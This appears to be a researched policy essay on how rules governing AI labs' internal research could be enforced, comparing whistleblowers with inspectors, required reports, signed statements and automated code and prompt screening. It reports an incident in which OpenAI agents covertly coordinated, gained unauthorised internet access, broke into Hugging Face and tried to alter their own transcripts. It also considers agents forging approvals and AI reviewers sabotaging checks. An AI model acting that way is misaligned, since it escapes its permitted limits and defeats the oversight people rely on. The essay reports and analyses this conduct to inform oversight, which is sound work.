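# Whistleblowers and other insiders as the means of enforcing rules on AI research inside labs

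## Rules on AI work inside labs, and the people who could report a breach

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of their most important work out of public view. They train and test new systems, and use them in their own research, before any customer has access. California, New York and the European Union have begun to regulate some of this activity, and researchers, think tanks and the companies themselves have proposed stricter rules. Enforcing any such rule depends on someone noticing when a company breaks it. Customers can't discover a forbidden experiment on a company's own computers the way they can discover a faulty product, so it may come to light only if someone who works there reports it.

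### What goes on inside a lab

Lab-internal AI work is all the research, training and use of AI systems that goes on inside a developer before a public release, or without one. It includes internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is past the prototype stage and already doing useful work. Companies often run these systems with fewer safeguards than the public versions, since the users are staff. They may also let the systems read and change the company's own code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. When AI systems design, run and analyse the research that improves AI, this is usually called automated AI research, or automated AI R&D.

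OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives enough detail to imagine how a team works. Suppose a researcher thinks that a change to the training data will make a model better at mathematics. She starts several coding agents, AI systems that can carry out long tasks using software tools. One writes the code for the change, another builds a test to measure the effect, and another monitors the trial run and looks for the cause if it crashes. Some of them start more agents to help. She checks in during the day, corrects one that has strayed from its task, and then decides whether to do a bigger run based on the result.

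In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Before June, it had used less agent work than human work. People set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Over the previous six months, they had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

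In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of AI's share of its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), the company's model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from 1% in March, on a scale developed by the nonprofit Epoch AI. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work but did none of the measured work fully autonomously, so "leads" does not mean that AI worked alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describes the same 26% as work that AI completed autonomously under only high-level human supervision, which is about the strongest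 reading the figure supports.

About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic screens each action before an agent carries it out. That month it made more than a billion of these screening decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

Automation has gone further in some tasks than in others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) separates engineering, which covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, from research. AI's share of engineering is already very high. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. But high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced in August.

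It is harder to establish from outside how much all this speeds up progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the question with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. Its main estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. By contrast, a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, noted that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking of public evidence showed no recent speed-up as of August. Mowshowitz's explanation is that the acceleration is clear only when one includes internal models that the public cannot use. Readers still have to take much of this on trust, because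 Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Progress through software and progress through chips

Most of what these agents do improves software. Chan and colleagues use "hardware advances" to mean more or better computing chips, and "software advances" to mean better data, algorithms, code and working methods, including changes that get a more capable system out of the same chips. Hardware advances usually take years of manufacturing and construction, but a company can use a better AI system in its own research almost immediately, and that system can then help find the next improvement.

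Whether such a loop would speed up or fade depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*, which measures the extra research labour that better AI supplies against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI does all the research, progress would fade if *r* were below 1, continue at the same rate if it were exactly 1, and accelerate if it were above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half. The data behind these estimates are thin, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent the acceleration.

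Chips should be easier for enforcers to track than algorithms, because they are made in a few factories and sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. A better algorithm needs no new building, which is one reason to expect software work to be hard to detect.

### Kinds of rule

Chan and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 internal agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorisation, broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. The models were unreleased, so a law that applies only when a company releases a product would not have covered them.

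Rules that do reach such work could take at least five forms. Two exist in law, in a fairly mild version.

| Kind of rule | What a breach might look like | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a published safety framework | A company skips a test that its framework promises | In law in California and New York; in the EU, mainly through a code of practice that companies sign |
| Duty to report internal risks | A summary to the authorities omits a dangerous finding about an internal model | In law in California and New York; partly in the EU |
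| Condition on using AI research agents | Agents start training runs without the monitoring that the rule requires | Proposed |
| Cap on pace | Internal models improve by more than the limit for the period | Proposed |
| Ban on some research | A team continues a forbidden project under another name | Proposed |

Kwon and Casper compared the existing laws as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both explicitly cover internal use. They require companies to submit quarterly summaries of that use and to review their own frameworks yearly. Neither law gives an independent party a way to verify what a company submits. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those the company builds and uses solely for scientific research. In September 2026, Chan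 and colleagues still judged that mandatory reporting schemes either cover internal AI research inadequately or fail to specify what companies should measure.

The stricter rules remain proposals. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making continued development conditional on safeguards such as robust monitoring of automated research, or limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They also raise the possibility of international agreements to prevent "destabilizing development" of highly capable systems, which could amount to a ban on some work. IFP proposes that the government set thresholds for the riskiest automated research and encourage companies that cross one to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely.

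Some of the companies have asked for rules themselves, though their statements aren't binding. OpenAI wants a legal requirement that developers publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic believes that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

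OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of how a conditional rule might work. It paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. On 7 August, after seeing early signs of dangerous hacking ability in a model called Astra, it confined work on that model to more secure environments. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. A company under a legal limit would have the same incentive to shift its computers to work the rule didn't cover, so an enforcer would need to know what the computers were doing as well as how many were running.

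### From a rule to a sanction

Enforcement has four steps, and it fails if any one of them fails. Lawmakers have to write a rule clear enough that people can recognise a breach. Someone has to learn that a breach may have happened (detection). An authority has to establish the facts from records and testimony (proof). Then a regulator or court has to impose a sanction, such as a fine or an order to stop.

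Suppose a rule bars AI agents from starting large training runs without human approval, and an engineer notices in a log that agents have been starting runs overnight. If she tells a regulator, it learns of a possible breach but doesn't yet have proof, because the runs may have been too small to count, or a manager may have approved them in a message she never saw. An investigator with the power to demand records could settle both points, but without her report might never have asked for the records.

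The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let officials request a company's code, data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. These could be strong proof of a breach, but Kwon and Casper point out that officials would already have to know which companies to investigate, and that a purely internal system gives off no signals. Officials would therefore need information that they could get only by using their powers of oversight. New York's law helps a little, because it requires developers to register. Registration makes a company a declared organisation, one that the authorities know about and can monitor, though it does not tell them which systems the company runs internally. A covert project, whose owners hide its existence, would not register.

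Vague drafting also makes breaches harder to detect. The California and New York laws both use the word "extensively" to set when internal use counts, and neither defines it. An employee who sees a new model spread through the company may not be able to tell whether it is a breach.

### Insiders and what they can do

An insider is anyone whose work gives them direct knowledge of a developer's internal activity. Most are employees, but contractors and board members also count. Embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with access much like an employee's, are insiders too. In September 2026, Anthropic said it planned to bring in such evaluators from several organisations to verify its safety practices and report incidents.

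A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. An internal report goes to someone in the company, such as a manager, the compliance office or the board, while an external report goes to a government body, the press or the public. An internal report may well lead the company to fix the problem, but it does not by itself help the state detect a breach, because only the company learns of it. Some governments run whistleblower programmes. These are central offices that receive and investigate tips, and offer protection and sometimes payment to the people who send them.

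Retaliation is punishment for making a report, such as dismissal, demotion or the loss of pay, including equity at companies that pay staff partly in shares. Contracts can also discourage people from reporting in the first place. A non-disclosure agreement is a promise to keep certain information secret. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can cover opinions and facts that are already public. An employee who has signed both may be unsure whether she can describe a danger, or even say that she is worried. The law may override these promises for some reports.

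People often use "whistleblowing" for several other acts. A leak is an unauthorised release of confidential information. It may expose a danger, in which case it can also be an external report, or it may reveal only a product launch date. Someone who resigns in protest shows disagreement but need not disclose anything the company did. A public letter is usually a request for a change of policy. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed one asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP took the letter seriously and built a long report around it, but observed that it gave no specific justification for its claims. The signatories were in a position to know about the danger they warned of, but they alleged no breach that an investigator could check. For enforcement,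 one person's report that a particular company ran a particular system without a required safeguard would be more useful.

People disagree about how much to rely on insiders to detect breaches. Some would make them the main means of detection, because they are already present where the work happens, and want better protection for those who come forward. Others would rely on inspectors, required reports and automated checks, which do not depend on an employee's willingness to risk a career. Chan and colleagues' proposals for standard indicators and outside auditors fit this second position, while IFP asks Congress for both incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A third position would limit what employees may disclose, because the details that reveal a breach may also help a competitor or a foreign government copy the research. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its cuts to METR's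 assessment, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

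## The case for insiders as the main means of detection

Most of the people who argue for relying on insiders came to the question through arms control. They asked how the United States and China could each check that the other had stopped developing dangerous AI, and concluded that research would be harder to monitor than computing chips. Most of the argument comes from *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. Scher asks how anyone would notice if forbidden research continued, and leaves open which research governments should forbid.

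Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Chips and the data centres that house them are the only inputs to AI with a notable physical footprint.
2. Much AI research needs few chips.
3. Monitoring from outside, which looks for things like buildings, power use and chip shipments, will therefore miss much of the research.
4. The people who do the research know about it.
5. Their reports are therefore the likeliest way for an authority to find out.

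The point about footprints rests on a comparison with older weapons programmes. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs uranium and plants to enrich it, which inspectors and satellites can look for. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect because it needs nothing comparable except chips, and not many of those. Harack, Trager and colleagues start from the same fact in *Verification for International AI Governance*, but conclude that international agreements should centre on chips, the input that is easiest to control. Both views can be right because they suit different rules. A limit on the size of training runs is a rule about chips, while a ban on a line of research or a duty to supervise AI agents governs what people do with the chips.

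The more people a project needs, the more people know about it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the contributors that developers had named for three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out others who could notice some violations, such as data centre maintenance staff, though automation may reduce the number of people involved. Baker and colleagues argue that large groups struggle to keep secrets, and that evading other checks involves still more people. For example, a government that built a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few firms with experience of such work, and someone at the firm might reveal the project.

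Scher lists eight mechanisms for dealing with covert projects in order of priority. Whistleblowers come first and intelligence gathering second, and he expects these two to detect covert projects most effectively. The order reflects his informal judgement of costs and benefits, since nobody has a record of violations from which to estimate how many each method would catch. Another advantage of whistleblower programmes is that they already exist in other fields, whereas Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of development.

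Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation RAND, are more guarded. They agree that whistleblower programmes are ready to use but call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal those accomplices are. Evidence about past whistleblowers does not resolve that uncertainty. In at least 90% of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation at fault, but that figure does not show how often anyone came forward.

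### How many chips research needs

The evidence that research needs few chips comes mainly from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Peter Barnett, who also works at MIRI, chose two leading models whose developers had described their methods in detail, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (from the Chinese company DeepSeek). He listed 36 innovations used in their pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total number of computing operations that went into all the models trained for it, including those in side experiments. Where he could, he also recorded the total computing power of the hardware, which can be expressed as a number of H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

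About half of the innovations took less hardware than eight H100s, so even a cap at that level would have ruled out only the other half. Researchers developed the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models, on eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the power of one H100. Barnett therefore concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically.

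Eight H100 chips cost roughly $250,000 in 2025 and fit in one server. By contrast, Epoch AI projected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, Colossus 2, would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* how small a site could be before governments would struggle to find it. They think a site with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and they think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

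People who rely on public information can miss data centres. Epoch AI maps American data centres partly from satellite images, but it acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases. It adds that the many sites under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

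Barnett's figure of eight H100s really describes research up to 2023, because his table gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations and for none of the eight from 2024. The table does give total operations for 2024. About half of the innovations on the full list used less than about 10^21 operations, but the median for 2024 is about 1.2 × 10^23, more than a hundred times as many. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s, the 2024 median would take about three months. A team that could wait that long could still use a small cluster, but a team in a race would want more chips.

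The longer trend supports the same conclusion. Hardware needs roughly doubled each year, and the operations used rose about two and a half times. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, the size at which Scher and colleagues become unsure whether governments could find a site. So research may be outgrowing the scale at which it is almost impossible to find, although 1,000 H100s would still be at most a tenth of what companies used to train a leading model in 2025.

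Research that takes few operations can still need many chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. But one of the nine, a method for splitting training across many machines, used hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

Barnett could count only published experiments, so he missed the failures along the way, which may have used far more computing power. He also had no data on closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he left out post-training, the later stages in which developers refine a model's behaviour and reasoning. These gaps matter because rules on lab-internal work would mostly cover closed labs. On the other hand, the leading labs had plenty of chips in the period he studied. A team that was short of chips, or trying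 to hide, would probably run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

### A draft treaty that relies partly on informants

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a full international agreement, with three articles on research and the people who do it. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit.

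They think limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, dangerous training would eventually be possible on ordinary consumer computers. They therefore want to restrict the research as well, though they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It covers better ways of training general-purpose systems, ways of spreading training over many sites, and advances in designing or making AI chips. An international body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which governments must stop. Governments may not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist prohibited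 research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

The line between controlled and prohibited research could move as the field changes, so a researcher might not know which side she was on. Article IX would therefore have each country set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers working near the line and explain the rules to them. The agency would also provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. The United States and China could check on each other by interviewing researchers, with an official from the researcher's own country present, and by placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The signatories could also keep track of where people with the relevant skills work.

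Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because there are so few such people. They counted 2,708 contributors named in publications on six leading models or model families, and estimated from this that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Perhaps only hundreds of these are critical to frontier work. Including everyone who attends the top AI conferences raises the number to about 70,000, and including anyone with basic technical knowledge of AI raises it to millions. Scher's later paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. Contacting that many people would be a large task but not an absurd one, at least while people do most of the research.

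Article X protects people who give credible information in good faith about an actual or planned violation. It covers employees, contractors, public officials and suppliers, as well as relatives and close associates whom the report puts at risk. Governments would have to prevent retaliation against them, and contracts forbidding such reports would be void. Member countries would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, because people who expose a state project may need protection from their own government. According to Scher and colleagues, the international system of nuclear inspections has no such protection. The article provides for "incentives" but leaves open whether to pay informants. Such payments might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

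A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The host country would have to let them in within 24 hours, but only once the agreement's Executive Council had approved the visit by consensus. Since the council's first members would be the United States and China, it seems either could block an inspection in its own territory.

Asylum would matter less in a national law on AI labs. But the law would still need to define violations clearly, as Article IX is meant to do, because employees can report a violation only if they know what counts as one. Baker and colleagues also suggest letting employees read, in confidence, some of what their employer tells the authorities, so that they can spot false statements, and letting them meet inspectors regularly in person.

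### What is visible from outside

Scher acknowledges that some research needs many chips. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on scale. A team that wants to advance the frontier will probably need many chips eventually, which will make its work easier to detect.

Suppose that governments monitored every large data centre they knew of. A hidden team could develop a new method on a few chips of its own, but would be tempted to use a monitored site to train a powerful model with it. Reviewers there could search the training code for new methods. This check would fail if the team had a large secret site. Scher also notes that the public evidence doesn't settle how badly a shortage of chips would hold research back.

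At a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, a forbidden experiment would be hard to spot however many chips it used, because it would run among many permitted ones. Outsiders already know that these companies use huge data centres and keep them busy. The conclusion that outside monitoring misses research therefore holds for the big labs too, but for a different reason from the one in the argument.

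Instruments at the data centre would be of limited help. Baker and colleagues expect that measurements of power use may help distinguish developing a model from everyday use of it, but consider them too coarse to check a ban on one specific kind of development. Scher and Thiergart think that even a rough classification of the computing work is likely to be difficult if a capable state is trying to fool the inspectors, although temporary access to the code would make it easier.

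Scher and Thiergart also describe a stricter method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips do, inspectors check it by running some of the work again, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. This could work for a ban on giant training runs, which use a large share of a site's chips, but it is a poor fit for research. Baker and colleagues accept that devices attached to the chips would leave a margin of error in which a small fraction of the computing could go undeclared. An experiment on a few dozen chips would fit easily within that margin.

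Research does leave traces, though. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists code and documents among the places where knowledge of new algorithms can be found. Scher expects researchers to write down their ideas and experiments because the work is difficult, and he thinks investigators with a search warrant could use these records. The claim that research has no physical footprint is therefore true mainly for people outside the company. An authority with the right to read the company's records would have more material than it could read, and would need a way to decide where to start.

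Scher ranks whistleblowers first for detecting covert projects, but for declared companies he prefers automated methods such as AI review of code. A secret project inside a well-known company falls between these two cases, because the authorities don't know it exists but do know whose records to ask for.

### One breach and the evidence it would leave

Suppose a law requires a named employee to approve each experiment before AI agents may start it. At a lab's 100,000-chip site, the agents send in requests faster than anyone can read them, so a team leader who is behind schedule asks an engineer to write a script that approves every request. Over the next three weeks the agents start 400 experiments, each on 64 chips, and no person looks at any of them.

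| Evidence | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters | The site's total power use, which would hardly change, since the chips would otherwise be doing other work | Which experiments ran, and who started them |
| Chip records | 400 jobs, with their start times, their size and the account that the agents used | Whether a person approved each job |
| Code history and approval log | The script, its author and its date, and 400 approvals that each came within a second of the request | Who asked for the script, and whether they believed that the law allowed it |
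| Staff | That people had stopped reading the requests, who decided this and why | The exact number and size of the experiments, since each person may know only a part |

All the useful evidence is inside the company. An outsider could learn at most the site's power use, which would reveal nothing. If the engineer went to the regulator in the first week, she could explain what the script did and name the log that would prove it. The regulator might otherwise never think to request that log. So far, the example supports the case for insiders.

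But the result depends on what the regulator routinely receives. If the law also required the company to submit its job records and approval log every month, a simple program could compare the two and pick out 400 approvals that came faster than anyone can read, and nobody would have to risk a career. The argument for insiders is strongest when the regulator has no regular way to check the company's records, which Kwon and Casper found to be the case under the California and New York laws.

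Staff would also matter more if the company covered its tracks or complied only on paper. The team leader could drop the script and click "approve" 400 times herself, a few minutes apart, without opening any of the requests. The chip records and the approval log would then look normal. Her colleagues might well know that she hadn't read the requests, but a regulator would be unlikely to find out except from them.

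The agents could also get round the approval step without human help. If they forged approvals, much as OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own transcripts during the Hugging Face break-in, staff would have nothing to report until one of them checked the records and noticed a problem.

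## The case for inspectors, required reports and automated checks

A regulator that already knows where a lab is doesn't have to wait for an employee to come forward. It can require regular reports, station inspectors in the building and use software to check the company's code and logs. Supporters of this approach would still rely on employees to report violations that routine checks miss.

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects, but he gives them no entry of their own on his separate list for declared organisations. That list has twelve entries in rough order of priority, starting with AI review of the company's code and then full-time auditors. Whistleblowing comes up only in an entry on outreach, under which officials would explain the rules to researchers and tell them how to report a breach.

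The two lists differ because the authorities need an informant to identify a covert project, whereas they already know about a declared lab and mainly need to search its records. Software can read far more of these records than any person, and it can protect trade secrets by showing inspectors only possible breaches. If these checks work, the authorities need employees mainly to reveal projects they don't know about and anything a known lab keeps out of the records that inspectors see.

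### Reports on automated research

Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report on their automated research, in a standard form, to governments and outside auditors. Some figures would help forecast whether progress is about to speed up, such as how a company divides its research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI agents. Others would measure what has already happened, including the share of research contributions that AI produces and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Companies would also explain how they decide to use agents more widely and how they oversee them in high-stakes decisions, and would report any incidents.

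A regulator would struggle to enforce a cap on pace without the efficiency figures. Incident reports would probably matter more for a rule about safeguards. For either rule, the form would have to define its terms tightly, since people have already read Anthropic's 26% figure in two quite different ways. The government would also need people who can interpret the answers. IFP asks Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year, and wants companies to share data on automation with the public as well.

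Chan and several other co-authors had written about such indicators in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026). Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) draw on that paper and turn the idea into a list of questions for companies in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* The questions cover any model that does work shaping the company's own research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. They would therefore cover a publicly available model that starts training runs inside the lab, which Kwon and Casper's definition of internal deployment excludes.

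They recommend that companies answer four questions first:

- Which worrying model behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The question about human review comes closest to exposing a breach like the one described earlier, in which a script approved 400 experiments that nobody had read. But the company could answer that a named employee had approved every one, and its managers might believe it. Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. The script ran for three weeks, so it could have started and stopped between two reports.

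Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will find the reports hard to verify. They still think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record would help regulators if a claim later proved false. That reasoning works only if somebody discovers the false claim, which takes an auditor, an accident or an employee. Charnock and colleagues also mention that a duty to publish may lead a company to examine its own practices less closely, to avoid having to disclose what it finds.

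Expert readers can catch some problems. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the results gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

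The public version of a report can also omit details that a regulator would want. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the confidential version, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which had read the confidential version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but if a law had set its threshold at two, a regulator would have wanted to know how close the company thought it was.

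### Statements signed by several employees

Another way to make a company's claims more reliable is to have individuals sign them. Scher describes a periodic statement, signed by perhaps five or more employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way or planned. He takes the idea from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's financial reports and sets criminal penalties for false statements.

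Such a statement contains almost no detail, but it is useful because of what people have to do before they sign it. A careful head of engineering will ask her staff whether there is anything she should know about. If she learns of a breach, she must lie, refuse to sign or get it stopped, and an unexplained refusal would give a regulator a reason to look more closely. She may also find it easier to withhold a signature than to start a complaint.

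Scher considers the method cheap but expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. A company hiding a project could choose five signatories who knew nothing about it. A regulator could make that harder by picking the signatories itself or changing them each time, but a project known to twenty people in a company of several thousand would still usually go undetected. The statement would work better for practices that many employees see, such as agents running without the required supervision.

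### Software that reads code and prompts

Under Scher's proposal for declared labs, an AI system would screen all of a lab's research and production code, and possibly its experiment logs and documents. If it found a new training algorithm, it could alert the inspectors that the code appeared to break the rules without revealing how the algorithm worked, which would partly address companies' worry about trade secrets. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security holes.

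A second check would apply to inference, or running a trained model to get answers or actions. Software would look for signs of forbidden research in the instructions people give to models, the tools the models use and what they produce. In a lab where agents write most of the code, this could catch a project while an agent is still planning it. Many companies already screen their models' work for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list.

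It is much harder to prove to an outsider that the screening covers everything. Inspectors would need to know that every piece of code goes through review and that nobody runs a model on chips outside the system. Users or agents might disguise forbidden work as something harmless. The reviewing AI must be competent and hard to trick, and it must not try to sabotage the check. That last condition is a concern at OpenAI, whose agents have already tried to alter their own transcripts.

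Scher also assumes a stricter regime than any now in force, an international halt under which OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving existing models but could not do frontier research. Under such a halt, a new training algorithm is itself evidence of a breach. Under a law that permits the research but requires safeguards, the same code would be legal, and the software would have to establish whether the lab had followed the right procedure. It could do so from a log in simple cases, but not where the answer depended on what a manager knew or intended.

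A cap on pace would need a different test. Outside evaluators could measure a lab's models at intervals and look for improvements that its declared research doesn't explain. Scher treats an unexplained improvement only as a reason to investigate, because nobody can yet reliably predict how much a given amount of work will improve a model. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes their scores less trustworthy, and evaluators can test only the models they receive.

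Some of Scher's proposals could undermine others. He suggests installing monitoring software, overseen by inspectors, on the work devices of high-risk researchers, and possibly having secure workplaces where personal devices are banned. These measures would make it harder to hide research, but they could also frighten an employee who wanted to contact a regulator or a journalist, particularly if she suspected that her employer could see the monitoring data too.

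Several of the technical methods, especially those that verify what chips are doing, also need significant research before anyone can use them. Until that research is done, even someone who accepts Scher's order of priority would have to rely on employees at declared labs more than that order implies.

### Inspectors on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They observe daily operations and check that the plant follows the rules. Chan and colleagues mention the commission, along with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, as models for placing independent people inside AI companies. Unlike a reader of quarterly reports, an inspector on site can ask for the log behind a figure and return the next day if the explanation makes no sense.

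An inspector can't watch everything. Anthropic's screening system blocked more than 21,000 agent actions in August 2026. Six inspectors doing nothing else would each have had to read about 160 of those per working day, and they would have seen none of the roughly one billion actions that the system allowed. Their time would be better spent testing the system itself. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities, Charnock and colleagues report. Enforcement therefore needs both automated checks to cover the volume of actions and inspectors to find out whether those checks work.

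### The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The assessors now embedded in AI labs are there at the companies' invitation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. He called this the key step in making it possible to verify any commitment to slow down. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

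Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than his promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access it has negotiated is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from its pledge.

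| Assessor | Subject | Notable restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, and its safety practices | Anthropic may require cuts to sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Apollo can't publish what employees tell it without OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
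| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour by models in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | The first phase covers that run alone |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

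The restriction on Transluce matters for rules on lab-internal work because the public will read only about models that OpenAI has released, even though Transluce's staff will examine at least one internal-only model over six weeks. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee oversees the company independently, but no regulator is listed as a recipient.

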